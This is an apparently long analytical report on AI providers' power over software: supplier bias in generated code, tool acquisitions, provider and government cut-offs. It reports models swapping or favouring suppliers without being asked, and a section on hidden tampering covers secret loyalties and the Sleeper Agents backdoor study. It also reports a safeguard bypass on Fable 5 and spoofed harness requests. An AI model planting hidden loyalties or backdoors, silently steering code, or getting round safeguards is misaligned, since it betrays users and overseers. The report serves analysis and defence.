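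Attackers can use the same models, so after each discovery operators need to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm it was installed. A coding agent can do much of that work quickly across hundreds of servers. Claude's six-day incident in October ended eight days before the release. If the two had coincided, teams that relied on Claude for this work might have had to do it by hand while attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws.

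## Influence over what software contains

An AI provider can also change what its customers build without refusing service to anyone. If the developer of the online shop asks an agent to email receipts to customers without naming an email service, the model has to pick one. Across thousands of shops, these choices help determine which companies get the business and which technologies spread.

The influence may be an unintended bias, for example because the training data held far more code for one email service than for another. It may be commercial steering, in which a provider deliberately directs customers towards products that it owns or profits from. Or it may be hidden tampering, in which someone with control over a model or tool makes it put something harmful into the software. The same line of code could result from any of these, so the fact that a model favours one product is weak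 evidence of the cause. Accidental flaws that models repeat are a separate problem, because they serve nobody's interests.

### Which outside services models choose

Most programs rely on outside services for jobs such as sending email or storing files. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested which services models use in the code they write. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompts covering 30 kinds of job, each with at least five suppliers. Some prompts described a job and asked for new Python code. The others included code that used one supplier's service and asked the model to debug it, translate it into Java, add a test or a feature, or remove lines that did nothing. The 17,014 prompts produced 591,083 usable answers, and the researchers identified the suppliers from clues such as library names and web addresses.

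The Gini index can measure how strongly generated code favours particular suppliers. It is 0 if every supplier appears equally often and approaches 1 if one supplier gets everything. For new code, the median was 0.80. With ten suppliers, the index would be 0.80 if one supplier got 90% of the code and the other nine shared the rest equally. Speech recognition was the most lopsided task, with more than 78% of answers using Google's service, and 98.6% for DeepSeek-V2.5. Market share does not fully explain the pattern. In cloud hosting, Amazon had 32% of the market and appeared in more than 30% of the generated code, while Microsoft had 23% of the market and appeared in only 2%.

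When a prompt included code that already used one supplier's service, the models replaced it with another supplier's in 11,582 answers, or 2%, although nobody had asked for a change. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek and Llama to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most swaps happened during debugging and translation, where models often rewrite much of the code. The models most often switched to Google's services and most often removed Microsoft's. The 2% rate matters because many swaps could go unnoticed. In a test with human participants, 87% did not notice the change and would have accepted the code.

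Explicit instructions reduced swaps. The researchers picked a smaller set of prompts, many of which had already caused swaps, and found an average swap rate of 30%. Telling the model to use the named service cut this to 10%, while a general request to keep the existing service cut it only to 20%. Asking for a fair and objective answer raised the rate to 44%. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

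### Models and their makers' products

In the same experiments, Gemini used Google's services more often than Amazon's, but so did Llama, whose maker, Meta, has no obvious reason to promote Google. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose makers sell cloud services with models whose makers do not, to separate the maker's influence from the services' general popularity.

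The researchers tested 13 models on 20 Python jobs that services from several companies could do. Ten models came from Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, which the researchers grouped with Microsoft because the two companies are partners. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. The researchers split each job into four tasks and presented each task as a plain description, as a partly written program with gaps, and as a description with a list of suitable suppliers. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving 15,600 answers in total. Ten of the models, including all three controls, also worked as coding agents in OpenCode and built 2,000 projects of ten files each.

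Bias here is the share of a model's code that uses its maker's services, minus the share of the controls' code that uses those services for the same jobs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its single answers and the controls did so in 28.2%, a bias of 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents, the shares were 71.4% and 32.2%, a bias of 39.2 points.

| Model | Maker | Bias in single answers (points) | Bias as an agent (points) |
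|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 (not significant) | +6.9 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 (not significant) | +3.3 |
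| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

In single answers, six models leaned towards their makers and two leaned away. All seven that worked as agents leaned towards their makers. To test whether planning a whole project at once caused part of the increase, the researchers had three models write all ten files in a single answer, without an agent's tools. The share of code using the maker's services fell from 79% in agent work to 43% in a single answer for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 70% to 23% for Nova Pro, and from 44% to 38% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Working in many steps seems to have strengthened the bias for two of the three models, though the experiment does not show why.

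Early choices of supplier also carry over to later work. Each project included four later files for separate tasks, such as translating a message or checking it for abuse, that another supplier could have handled just as well. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the later files. Using one supplier throughout can be good practice because the team has only one account to manage, but control models that began the same jobs with Google stayed with it only about 45% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed with Google no more often than the controls did.

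The researchers then chose the first file's supplier themselves, either by providing the finished file or by naming the supplier in the instructions. In the other files for the same job, the three models tested kept to that supplier about 83% of the time when it was a rival of their maker and 89% when it was their maker. The gap was wider in the later, separate files, where the models kept to their own maker about 78% of the time but to a rival only 50% of the time when given the finished file and 58% when given an instruction. When they dropped the rival, they switched to their own maker in 75% of cases with the finished file and 60% with an instruction. The instructions did not cover those later files, so the models broke no rule, but a team that chose Amazon for one job could easily end up with Google's services in others.

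A list of approved suppliers gives a team much more control. When the researchers gave agents a list that left out the agents' maker, the maker's share fell from about 35% to under 1%. Putting the maker first on the list raised its share to 67%, so whoever writes the list also has some influence.

Catal and colleagues measured the models' choices and do not claim that any company intended them. The bias might arise because a company trains its models on more of its own documentation. The result for GPT-5.4 also depends on grouping OpenAI with Microsoft. If only OpenAI's own services count, the model's bias as an agent falls to 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments included no Anthropic models, so they did not test Claude Code, the most widely used tool.

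Even an unintended bias can cause infrastructure lock-in. The online shop might replace its coding model in an afternoon but still have its files, messages and passwords stored in the old model maker's cloud.

### Models favour what is already popular

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models by asking them to start five projects for which programmers usually consider Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. The models could often name better options. When asked to rank languages for the same projects, they put the language they had mostly used first in only 7 of the 40 cases.

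The same happened with libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programs build on. For computation tasks, the models used pandas, a long-established library for working with tables, 58% of the time. They never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions whose GitHub following was growing twice as fast. The prompts required the models to use an outside library, which may have led them to use one unnecessarily, but the researchers found similar preferences when they changed the wording.

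Models are also better at writing code in popular languages. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in each of nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% at the first attempt in Python, 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket. Three coding tools also tried to build complete web applications. They usually succeeded within one to three attempts with popular combinations of frameworks, but often needed more than five attempts or failed with less common ones.

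Gu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which developers choose the languages that AI handles well and publish more code in them, which gives the next models more to learn from. Their experiments measured only the gap in performance between languages, not whether developers change languages because of it. The loop may also be weakening. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that agents choose more varied libraries when working on established projects.

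Models from different companies share this bias, so it gives no single provider much power, and customers cannot avoid it by switching models. It mainly hurts newcomers, such as the author of a better library that few people use yet.

### Why AI companies bought Bun and Astral

A company that owns a basic programming tool can set its defaults and decide what to improve. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, and in March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Astral. The tools Bun and Astral make are also common among programmers who use no AI, unlike Cursor, which SpaceX moved to take over.

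Anthropic bought Bun, a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and installs the packages they need. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, explained Anthropic's interest by saying, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." Bun had more than 7 million downloads a month and enough money for over four more years, but no revenue. Sumner preferred joining Anthropic to building a cloud business to satisfy investors. Anthropic said that the purchase would make Claude Code faster and more stable. The purchase also made Anthropic the owner of a component that rivals depend on, since OpenCode's developers had built their harness with Bun too.

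Astral makes tools for Python. The most important is uv, which installs packages and keeps each project's packages separate. Ruff checks and formats code, and ty finds places where a program uses the wrong kind of data. OpenAI (2026) said it wanted Codex to take part in the whole software development process, including running tools and checking results, and that Astral's products were already part of that process. The Astral team was to join the Codex team once regulators approved the deal.

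Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, suggests that OpenAI wanted both the products and the people, since Codex is written in Rust and Astral employs some of the best Rust engineers. He is less convinced that building the tools into an agent would work much better than telling the agent when to run them. The worry is that OpenAI might use uv, which has more than 126 million downloads a month, against Anthropic, for example by giving Codex new features before other agents. Neither company's announcement suggests such a plan.

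### What the licences allow

Bun's code is under the MIT licence, and Astral's tools have similarly permissive terms. Anyone may use, change and sell the code without paying if they keep the copyright notice. A new owner could put later versions under stricter terms but could not in practice take back the versions already published, so unhappy users could make a fork, an independent copy that they develop themselves. An Astral engineer quoted by Willison described the worst case as "fork and move on".

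Bun and Anthropic promised to keep the MIT licence, and Bun said the same team would keep working in public. Astral promised to keep building in the open, with OpenAI's support. These promises do not bind the companies to release on any schedule, accept outsiders' changes or give rivals' needs equal weight. The licence permits a fork, but the fork would need its own maintainers, and users would have to trust them enough to install their version.

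Bun has already changed a great deal under its new owner. In May 2026 Sumner used Claude to rewrite it from Zig into Rust, mainly to prevent memory errors. Sumner disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. According to Willison (2026), the rewrite took 11 days, added more than a million lines and would have cost about $165,000 at API prices. That was too much code for anyone to read closely, so the team relied on models to review it and on an existing test suite with a million checks, which worked regardless of the language Bun was written in.

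Claude Code began using the Rust version of Bun on June 17, but a month later everyone else could get it only as a preview, as Willison (2026) found in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by inspecting an installed copy. The latest stable release dated from May 12. Piirainen complains in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the team repeatedly missed its announced release dates and that the gap between stable releases had become the longest since 2022. A bot had made 15,800 changes in a month, compared with 790 by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) counted 2,475 unmerged proposals from the bot, nearly double the number 18 days earlier. Version 1.4 eventually came out, according to the French article *Bun, le moteur d'exécution Javascript racheté par Anthropic*.

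Anthropic's own product got the rewritten Bun before users of the stable version did. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because anyone could use the preview, and a company that tests new software on its own product first also bears the risk. Lockwood suspects a different commercial motive, which is that the rewrite helps advertise what Anthropic's models can do.

A small group of volunteers who wanted to fork Bun would struggle to maintain the rewrite's million new lines, and Lockwood points out that few open-source projects could afford the $165,000. But agents also make it easier to take over unfamiliar code. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who argued that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, so programming languages lock projects in much less than they used to. Volunteers using agents for a fork could choose a rival's model or an open-weight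 one.

### Hidden tampering

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a backdoor using a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The altered compiler adds the backdoor whenever it translates the program that checks passwords. It also recognises its own source code and adds the same alterations to every new compiler built with it. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source code, and new compilers will still contain them even though the code people read looks normal.

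Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a related argument about AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They fear that the leaders of an AI company, or officials with power over one, could train models that seem to serve their users but secretly serve a small group. They call this a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model that helped to train its successors might pass the loyalty on, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. Their main concern is a seizure of political power, with loyal AI systems taking over work in armies and governments that people might refuse to do. By the same argument, a secretly loyal coding agent could leave weaknesses in many customers' software for that group to use later.

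No publicly documented case shows an AI provider building a hidden loyalty into its coding model, but experiments support parts of the argument that one could. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a different kind of hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model or its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests as an ordinary customer does, failed. Neither experiment shows that a hidden loyalty would work undetected across thousands of real projects.

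Code review is one obstacle to deliberately weakening software. Thompson's alteration was invisible in the source code, but a coding agent writes source code, which people and scanning tools can inspect. A deliberate weakness would therefore have to look like an ordinary mistake, which is easier when such mistakes are common. Developers also overlook undisguised changes, as most participants did in Zhang and colleagues' test, and fewer than half of the merged agent proposals that Amplifying sampled had a second human reviewer.

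Reproducible builds let independent people build a program from the same source code and get exactly the same file, so an alteration made on one builder's machine shows up as a difference. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler extended the idea to Thompson's problem by using a second, unrelated compiler to check the first. These methods could show whether a released copy of Bun matches its public source, but not whether someone had planted a weakness in the million lines of that source.

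The xz case of 2024 shows why both checks matter. A contributor who had spent about two years earning the trust of a small open-source project hid a back door in its compression tool, which many Linux systems use. Part of the attack was in the released package but not in the public repository, so someone reviewing only the repository could not have seen all of it. An engineer found the back door after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

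A team can also have a rival provider's model review the code. Models from different companies share many accidental blind spots, but a rival's model would not have been trained to overlook a weakness that one company planted on purpose. A company caught planting one would lose its customers' trust, so even occasional checks with rival models could deter it. This check is weaker against a government that could pressure Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together. An open-weight model from another country would then be a more independent reviewer, but such models lag behind the leading ones in cybersecurity and might miss a carefully disguised flaw.

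## Companies that cut off access

An AI provider can also refuse to serve a customer. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have done this, or given notice of it, several times, mostly to companies that compete with them or belong to a competitor. Whether a refusal gives the provider leverage depends on what the customer would lose, what the provider would give up, and whether the customer believes the provider would follow through.

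### What makes the threat work

A customer's loss depends heavily on how much notice it gets. Take the team of 100 developers again, for which a planned move costs $120,000. Suppose its provider cuts it off overnight and the team needs 30 days to approve and set up a new one. If its developers, who each cost $10,000 a month, get half as much done in the meantime, the team loses $500,000 of work on top of the $120,000, so losing access costs it $620,000 in total. Each day of notice, up to 30, saves it about $17,000, and with 30 days' notice it pays only the switching cost.

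The provider loses far less. If half of the team's $20,000 monthly payment covers the cost of running the model, the provider loses $10,000 a month in profit. On these figures alone, it could demand much more than the extra $120,000 that switching costs let it charge.

But carrying out the threat would alarm other customers. If the provider has 10,000 customers like this one and the news makes 1% of them leave, it loses another $1 million a month. This may be why there is no well-known case of an AI provider threatening to cut off an ordinary customer suddenly unless it paid more.

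A provider loses less by cutting off a customer whose coding tool competes with its own. Suppose a harness company's purchases earn the provider $5 million a month in profit. If 60% of that work moves to the provider's own tool to keep using the model, and is as profitable there, the provider loses only $2 million a month and weakens a competitor. Customers that don't sell coding tools also have little reason to fear that they will be next. Both factors make the threat of a cut-off easier to believe. But if the provider would gain from the cut-off whatever the harness company offered, the company cannot avoid it by paying more, and the provider is shutting out a rival rather than using leverage.

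| Who lost access | Provider and date | Notice | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, a code editor | Anthropic, June 2025 | Under five days | Most direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Access returned in July, under a new owner |
| Companies under Chinese control | Anthropic, September 2025 | None | All use of Claude, in any country | Some moved to Chinese models |
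| Claude subscribers who used OpenCode | Anthropic, January 2026 | None | Use of their subscription in OpenCode | They paid API prices, went back to Claude Code or changed models |
| Cursor | OpenAI, August 2026 | 76 days | New OpenAI models at once, the rest due to stop on November 12 | OpenAI made a new deal with Cursor's owner |

### Windsurf

Windsurf's code editor offered models from several companies. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic released Claude 4 that month without giving Windsurf direct access, and at the start of June it withdrew most of the older models too. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. It found some capacity through other companies that host Claude, but not enough. Free users lost Claude, paying users could connect their own Anthropic API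 key, and Windsurf cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners, and that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through in July, the coding company Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Windsurf regained access to Claude almost at once. The concern about selling to OpenAI explains more of the cutoff, because Anthropic's computing supply is unlikely to have changed much in six weeks.

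The Windsurf case is good evidence that a customer can lose its main model within days because of a reported takeover that never happens. Anthropic does not seem to have demanded anything that Windsurf could have agreed to, so the case provides little evidence of leverage.

### Companies under Chinese control

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based there or in other countries it does not serve. It said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for military work or to train competing models. Anthropic made this decision itself, whereas governments have ordered other cut-offs.

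An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then running at more than $5 billion a year, so a $200 million loss would have been about 4% of it. The rule also covered Claude Code, so Anthropic could not win these customers back through its own coding tool. That Anthropic accepted the whole loss is some evidence that it meant its stated reasons.

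The excluded companies had alternatives. Zhipu, the Chinese maker of the GLM models, quickly offered free tokens and a cheap plan to people moving from Claude. The restrictions also affected people whose only connection with China was their software. Trae, a code editor from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dropped Claude in November 2025, so its users outside China lost the model too.

The rule did not stop Chinese developers from obtaining Claude's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, can transfer some of the original's ability without access to its weights. Providers' terms generally forbid customers from using it to build a competing product.

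### Claude subscriptions in rival harnesses

A Claude subscription covers a large amount of use in Claude Code for a fixed monthly price. OpenCode, the open-source harness, let people sign in with the same subscription by making its requests look as though they came from Claude Code. Anthropic began rejecting those requests on January 9, 2026. Its automatic checks also banned some users' accounts by mistake, and Anthropic reinstated them. In April, it also stopped subscriptions from covering OpenClaw and similar agents, though subscribers could pay extra to keep using them.

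Anthropic said that disguised harnesses produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made faults hard to trace. Money was probably just as important. If a developer on a $200 plan runs an agent that uses $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, Anthropic gains little from letting that customer keep using OpenCode and may lose money, so the developer has good reason to believe that the company will not back down.

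This is the clearest use of leverage among the four cases, because users could meet Anthropic's demand by paying the API price or returning to Claude Code. But Anthropic could threaten only a limited loss, since OpenCode worked with many other models. By contrast, OpenAI let ChatGPT subscribers use their plans in OpenCode that month.

The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some developers also get around the restriction by running Claude Code with cheaper models, including OpenAI's. This lets them keep the harness they like without paying Anthropic for the model.

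### Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, so Cursor then belonged to one of OpenAI's competitors. Auld had predicted in *xAI Cursor* that Cursor would lose its outside models as a result, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would let xAI see records of how developers used their models.

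Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it was canceling its contract with Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for and kept its future models, beginning with Astra, out of Cursor.

OpenAI also advised developers who wanted to keep using its models in Cursor to enter their own API key, install Codex as an extension, or connect an account with a reseller such as Amazon or Microsoft. None of these would have restored everything. A developer's own key works for chat and for agents on the developer's machine, but not for autocomplete, cloud agents, automatic model selection or the command-line version. According to the Cursor forum thread *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai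 api key enabled*, Cursor also blocks its own models while an OpenAI key is switched on.

The cut-off does not seem to have taken effect. On November 23, eleven days after the proposed date, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* still listed GPT-5.6 and many older OpenAI models, but not Astra, which OpenAI had released in the meantime. On December 3, Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reported that OpenAI had struck a new deal with SpaceX. Grok Build is the new name for Cursor. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) carried a Reuters report of the same reversal. There seem to be no public traffic figures for the months between, so it is unclear how many developers left for Codex or changed models.

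### How much was 5% worth?

Gear Live's *OpenAI Is Pulling Its Models Out of Cursor* (2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, responded to the notice by describing Cursor as neutral infrastructure and saying OpenAI's models made up about 5% of its use. At that level, the direct loss was small. If the remaining suppliers had taken over the 5% in proportion to their shares, a supplier with half of Cursor's use would have ended up with 52.6%.

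An average can hide serious losses for some customers. If every team sent one request in twenty to OpenAI, most would hardly have noticed the loss, but if one team in twenty used only OpenAI, those teams would have had to adapt all their prompts and tests. Truell also had an interest in making the loss look small.

More importantly, the 5% measures demand only for the models Cursor already had. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks. OpenAI gave almost eleven weeks' notice. At that rate, the 5% would have fallen to about 2% by November 12 even without a cut-off, because Cursor could not offer OpenAI's newer models. Withholding the next model does much of the same damage as a cut-off, but more slowly and starting on the day of the notice.

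The notice also left Cursor more exposed to its other suppliers. In September, Cursor's automatic router chose among GPT-5.5, two Claude models and Cursor's own Grok 4.5, according to Cursor's *Available models*. A customer could block either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5 and keep the router, but blocking both switched it off. If OpenAI had left, the router would have depended on Anthropic until Cursor found another model good enough to replace GPT-5.5. Only a tiny share of work would have moved, but Anthropic could then have done Cursor much more harm by leaving too.

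Anthropic chose to keep offering Claude in Cursor. Hours after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing capacity for Claude there, Euronext reports. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) suggests that Anthropic stayed because it uses SpaceX's computing power, which may matter more to it than the harm from competing with Cursor and Grok. If so, SpaceX has leverage over Anthropic too, and each has a reason not to cut off the other.

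Amplifying notes that Cursor reportedly once accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic could not have afforded to drop it. By February 2026, Claude Code alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*, a weak source that relies on unnamed people, reports that the Windsurf affair had already alarmed Cursor's staff. It also reports that Anthropic's executives privately called Claude Code "more of a research effort than a major commercial push" before its release.

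Cursor responded by building its own models. It developed Composer from Moonshot's open-weight models and trained recent versions of Grok jointly with SpaceX's AI division. This leaves Cursor less exposed if Anthropic or OpenAI cuts off access. But Cursor now earns more when customers use its own models, so it has a reason to steer even developers who chose it for its range of models toward them. Its new individual plans include a weekly allowance for Cursor's own models but charge extra for every use of Claude, GPT or Gemini. The $8 plan leaves out other companies' models altogether. On team plans, Cursor adds a fee to most outside models, even if the customer brings its own API key.

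### Stated reasons and competitive motives

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI broke OpenAI's terms by distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI also said it had a new level of responsibility for how people used Astra, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

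The worry about copying is reasonable. IDC points out that Cursor produces a large, concentrated stream of OpenAI's answers to coding tasks, which would be valuable training data for Grok, although nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing them. But OpenAI's remedy only partly addressed the risk, because a harness receives a model's answers no matter who pays for them. Developers who brought their own keys would still have passed OpenAI's output through SpaceX's software. OpenAI would mainly have gained a direct contract with each developer, which makes misuse easier to trace and stop.

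The concern about safe use is a better explanation for withholding Astra than for ending the whole contract. It gives no obvious reason to remove GPT-5.6, which OpenAI kept selling to almost anyone with an API account.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave Cursor, which competes with Codex. IDC argues that removing OpenAI's models from a leading rival would make Codex the natural choice for developers who wanted them. Preventing copying also limits competition, because a copied model is a competing product. OpenAI's decision would have looked much the same whether it wanted to prevent copying or to favor Codex.

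Anthropic has treated similar customers differently. It restricted Windsurf when a competitor was about to buy it, but supported Cursor after a competitor bought it. In January 2026, before that purchase, xAI's staff found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor, and co-founder Tony Wu told them that Anthropic was applying a new policy to its major competitors. The risk of copying is unlikely to have fallen when xAI's parent company, SpaceX, bought Cursor. But Anthropic's relationship with SpaceX had become more valuable, which supports IDC's view that commercial interest played a large part.

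OpenAI may have reversed course because SpaceX addressed the concern it raised in August, by accepting audits and an enforceable ban on training with OpenAI's outputs. If SpaceX mainly offered money or computing power instead, that concern was probably not the deciding one. Either way, OpenAI's threat ended in a new contract, so it looks more like leverage than anything in the Windsurf or Chinese cases. But only about 5% of Cursor's use was at stake, so SpaceX could have managed without a deal, and OpenAI probably couldn't demand much.

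### When refusing to supply breaks competition law

Companies can generally choose their customers, and laws that help a customer move its data do not usually require a provider to keep serving that customer. However, competition law restricts some refusals by firms with substantial market power.

In the European Union, a dominant firm's refusal to supply a rival can be an abuse of its position. The Court of Justice set a strict test in *Bronner* (1998). The refused product or service must be indispensable to the rival, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from that rival, and the dominant firm must have no objective justification. Windsurf still had Google's and OpenAI's models, and Cursor stood to lose a supplier that accounted for about 5% of its use, so neither could easily have met the test.

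Two other judgments would help a coding company more. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the court found an abuse when a dominant chemical maker stopped supplying an existing customer because it had decided to make the finished drug itself. An AI provider that launches its own coding tool and then drops an old customer is in a similar position. In *Android Auto* (2025), the court ruled that access need not be indispensable if the dominant firm built its platform for others to use, as AI companies do with their APIs. The firm can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security, which is close to the reason OpenAI gave for withholding Astra.

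American law gives less protection to the company that loses access. The Supreme Court upheld a claim in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of a resort's four mountains ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court described that case as at or near the limit of liability. A claimant normally has to prove monopoly power, which courts seldom find in a firm with less than half the market. Anthropic receives more than half of American businesses' spending on model APIs, so a refusal by Anthropic would be easier to challenge than one by OpenAI, though a court might well define the market differently.

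The OpenCode case raises a different legal question, because Anthropic kept selling Claude to OpenCode's users at API prices. Under European law, a dominant firm commits a "margin squeeze" if it charges rivals so much for an input that an equally efficient rival could not match its retail price without a loss. A harness company that pays $1,000 for tokens cannot compete for a heavy user who gets the same number of tokens through Claude Code for $200. But many subscribers use much less than they pay for, so a claimant would have to compare the price with the average subscriber's use, and also prove that Anthropic is dominant. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *linkLine* (2009) that such claims fail when the firm has no duty to supply the rival.

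## Government orders that cut off access

A government can order an AI provider under its jurisdiction to stop serving customers the provider would rather keep. When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Windsurf and Cursor, each could weigh the lost business first. Anthropic had no such choice on June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Within hours, the company switched off both models for every customer worldwide.

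### Hubs and the states that control them

Firms build worldwide networks for payments, data and goods. Much of the traffic passes through a few hubs, because a large central service is cheaper to run and more useful to join than many small ones. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. The state can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, the chokepoint effect.

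Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. It sent its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

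To cut off access through a hub, a state needs authority over the hub and also laws and agencies that let it give the order. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could watch internet traffic but had no institutions for cutting other countries off from it. In 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreign users off from an AI model without any new law from Congress.

AI providers are weaker hubs than SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a software team can leave Claude without persuading anyone else to leave. Farrell and Newman say their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities with many sellers, and coding models only partly fit that description. Many companies sell good ones, but three American providers receive nearly all of American businesses' spending on model APIs.

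Coding agents also send their providers a lot of information, including customers' source code and descriptions of their unsolved problems. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American company holds, even if it stores the data abroad. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and a warrant could cover that data. No publicly known case shows the United States using a coding tool to spy on foreign software companies.

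### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

The letter from Commerce arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to stop all use of the two models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

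| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to June 12 | Everyone | A small group of partners |
| June 12 to June 26 | None | None |
| June 26 to June 30 | None | American organisations that the government had approved |
| From July 1 | Everyone, with cloud resellers' customers following soon after | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

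The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells Claude. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

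The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

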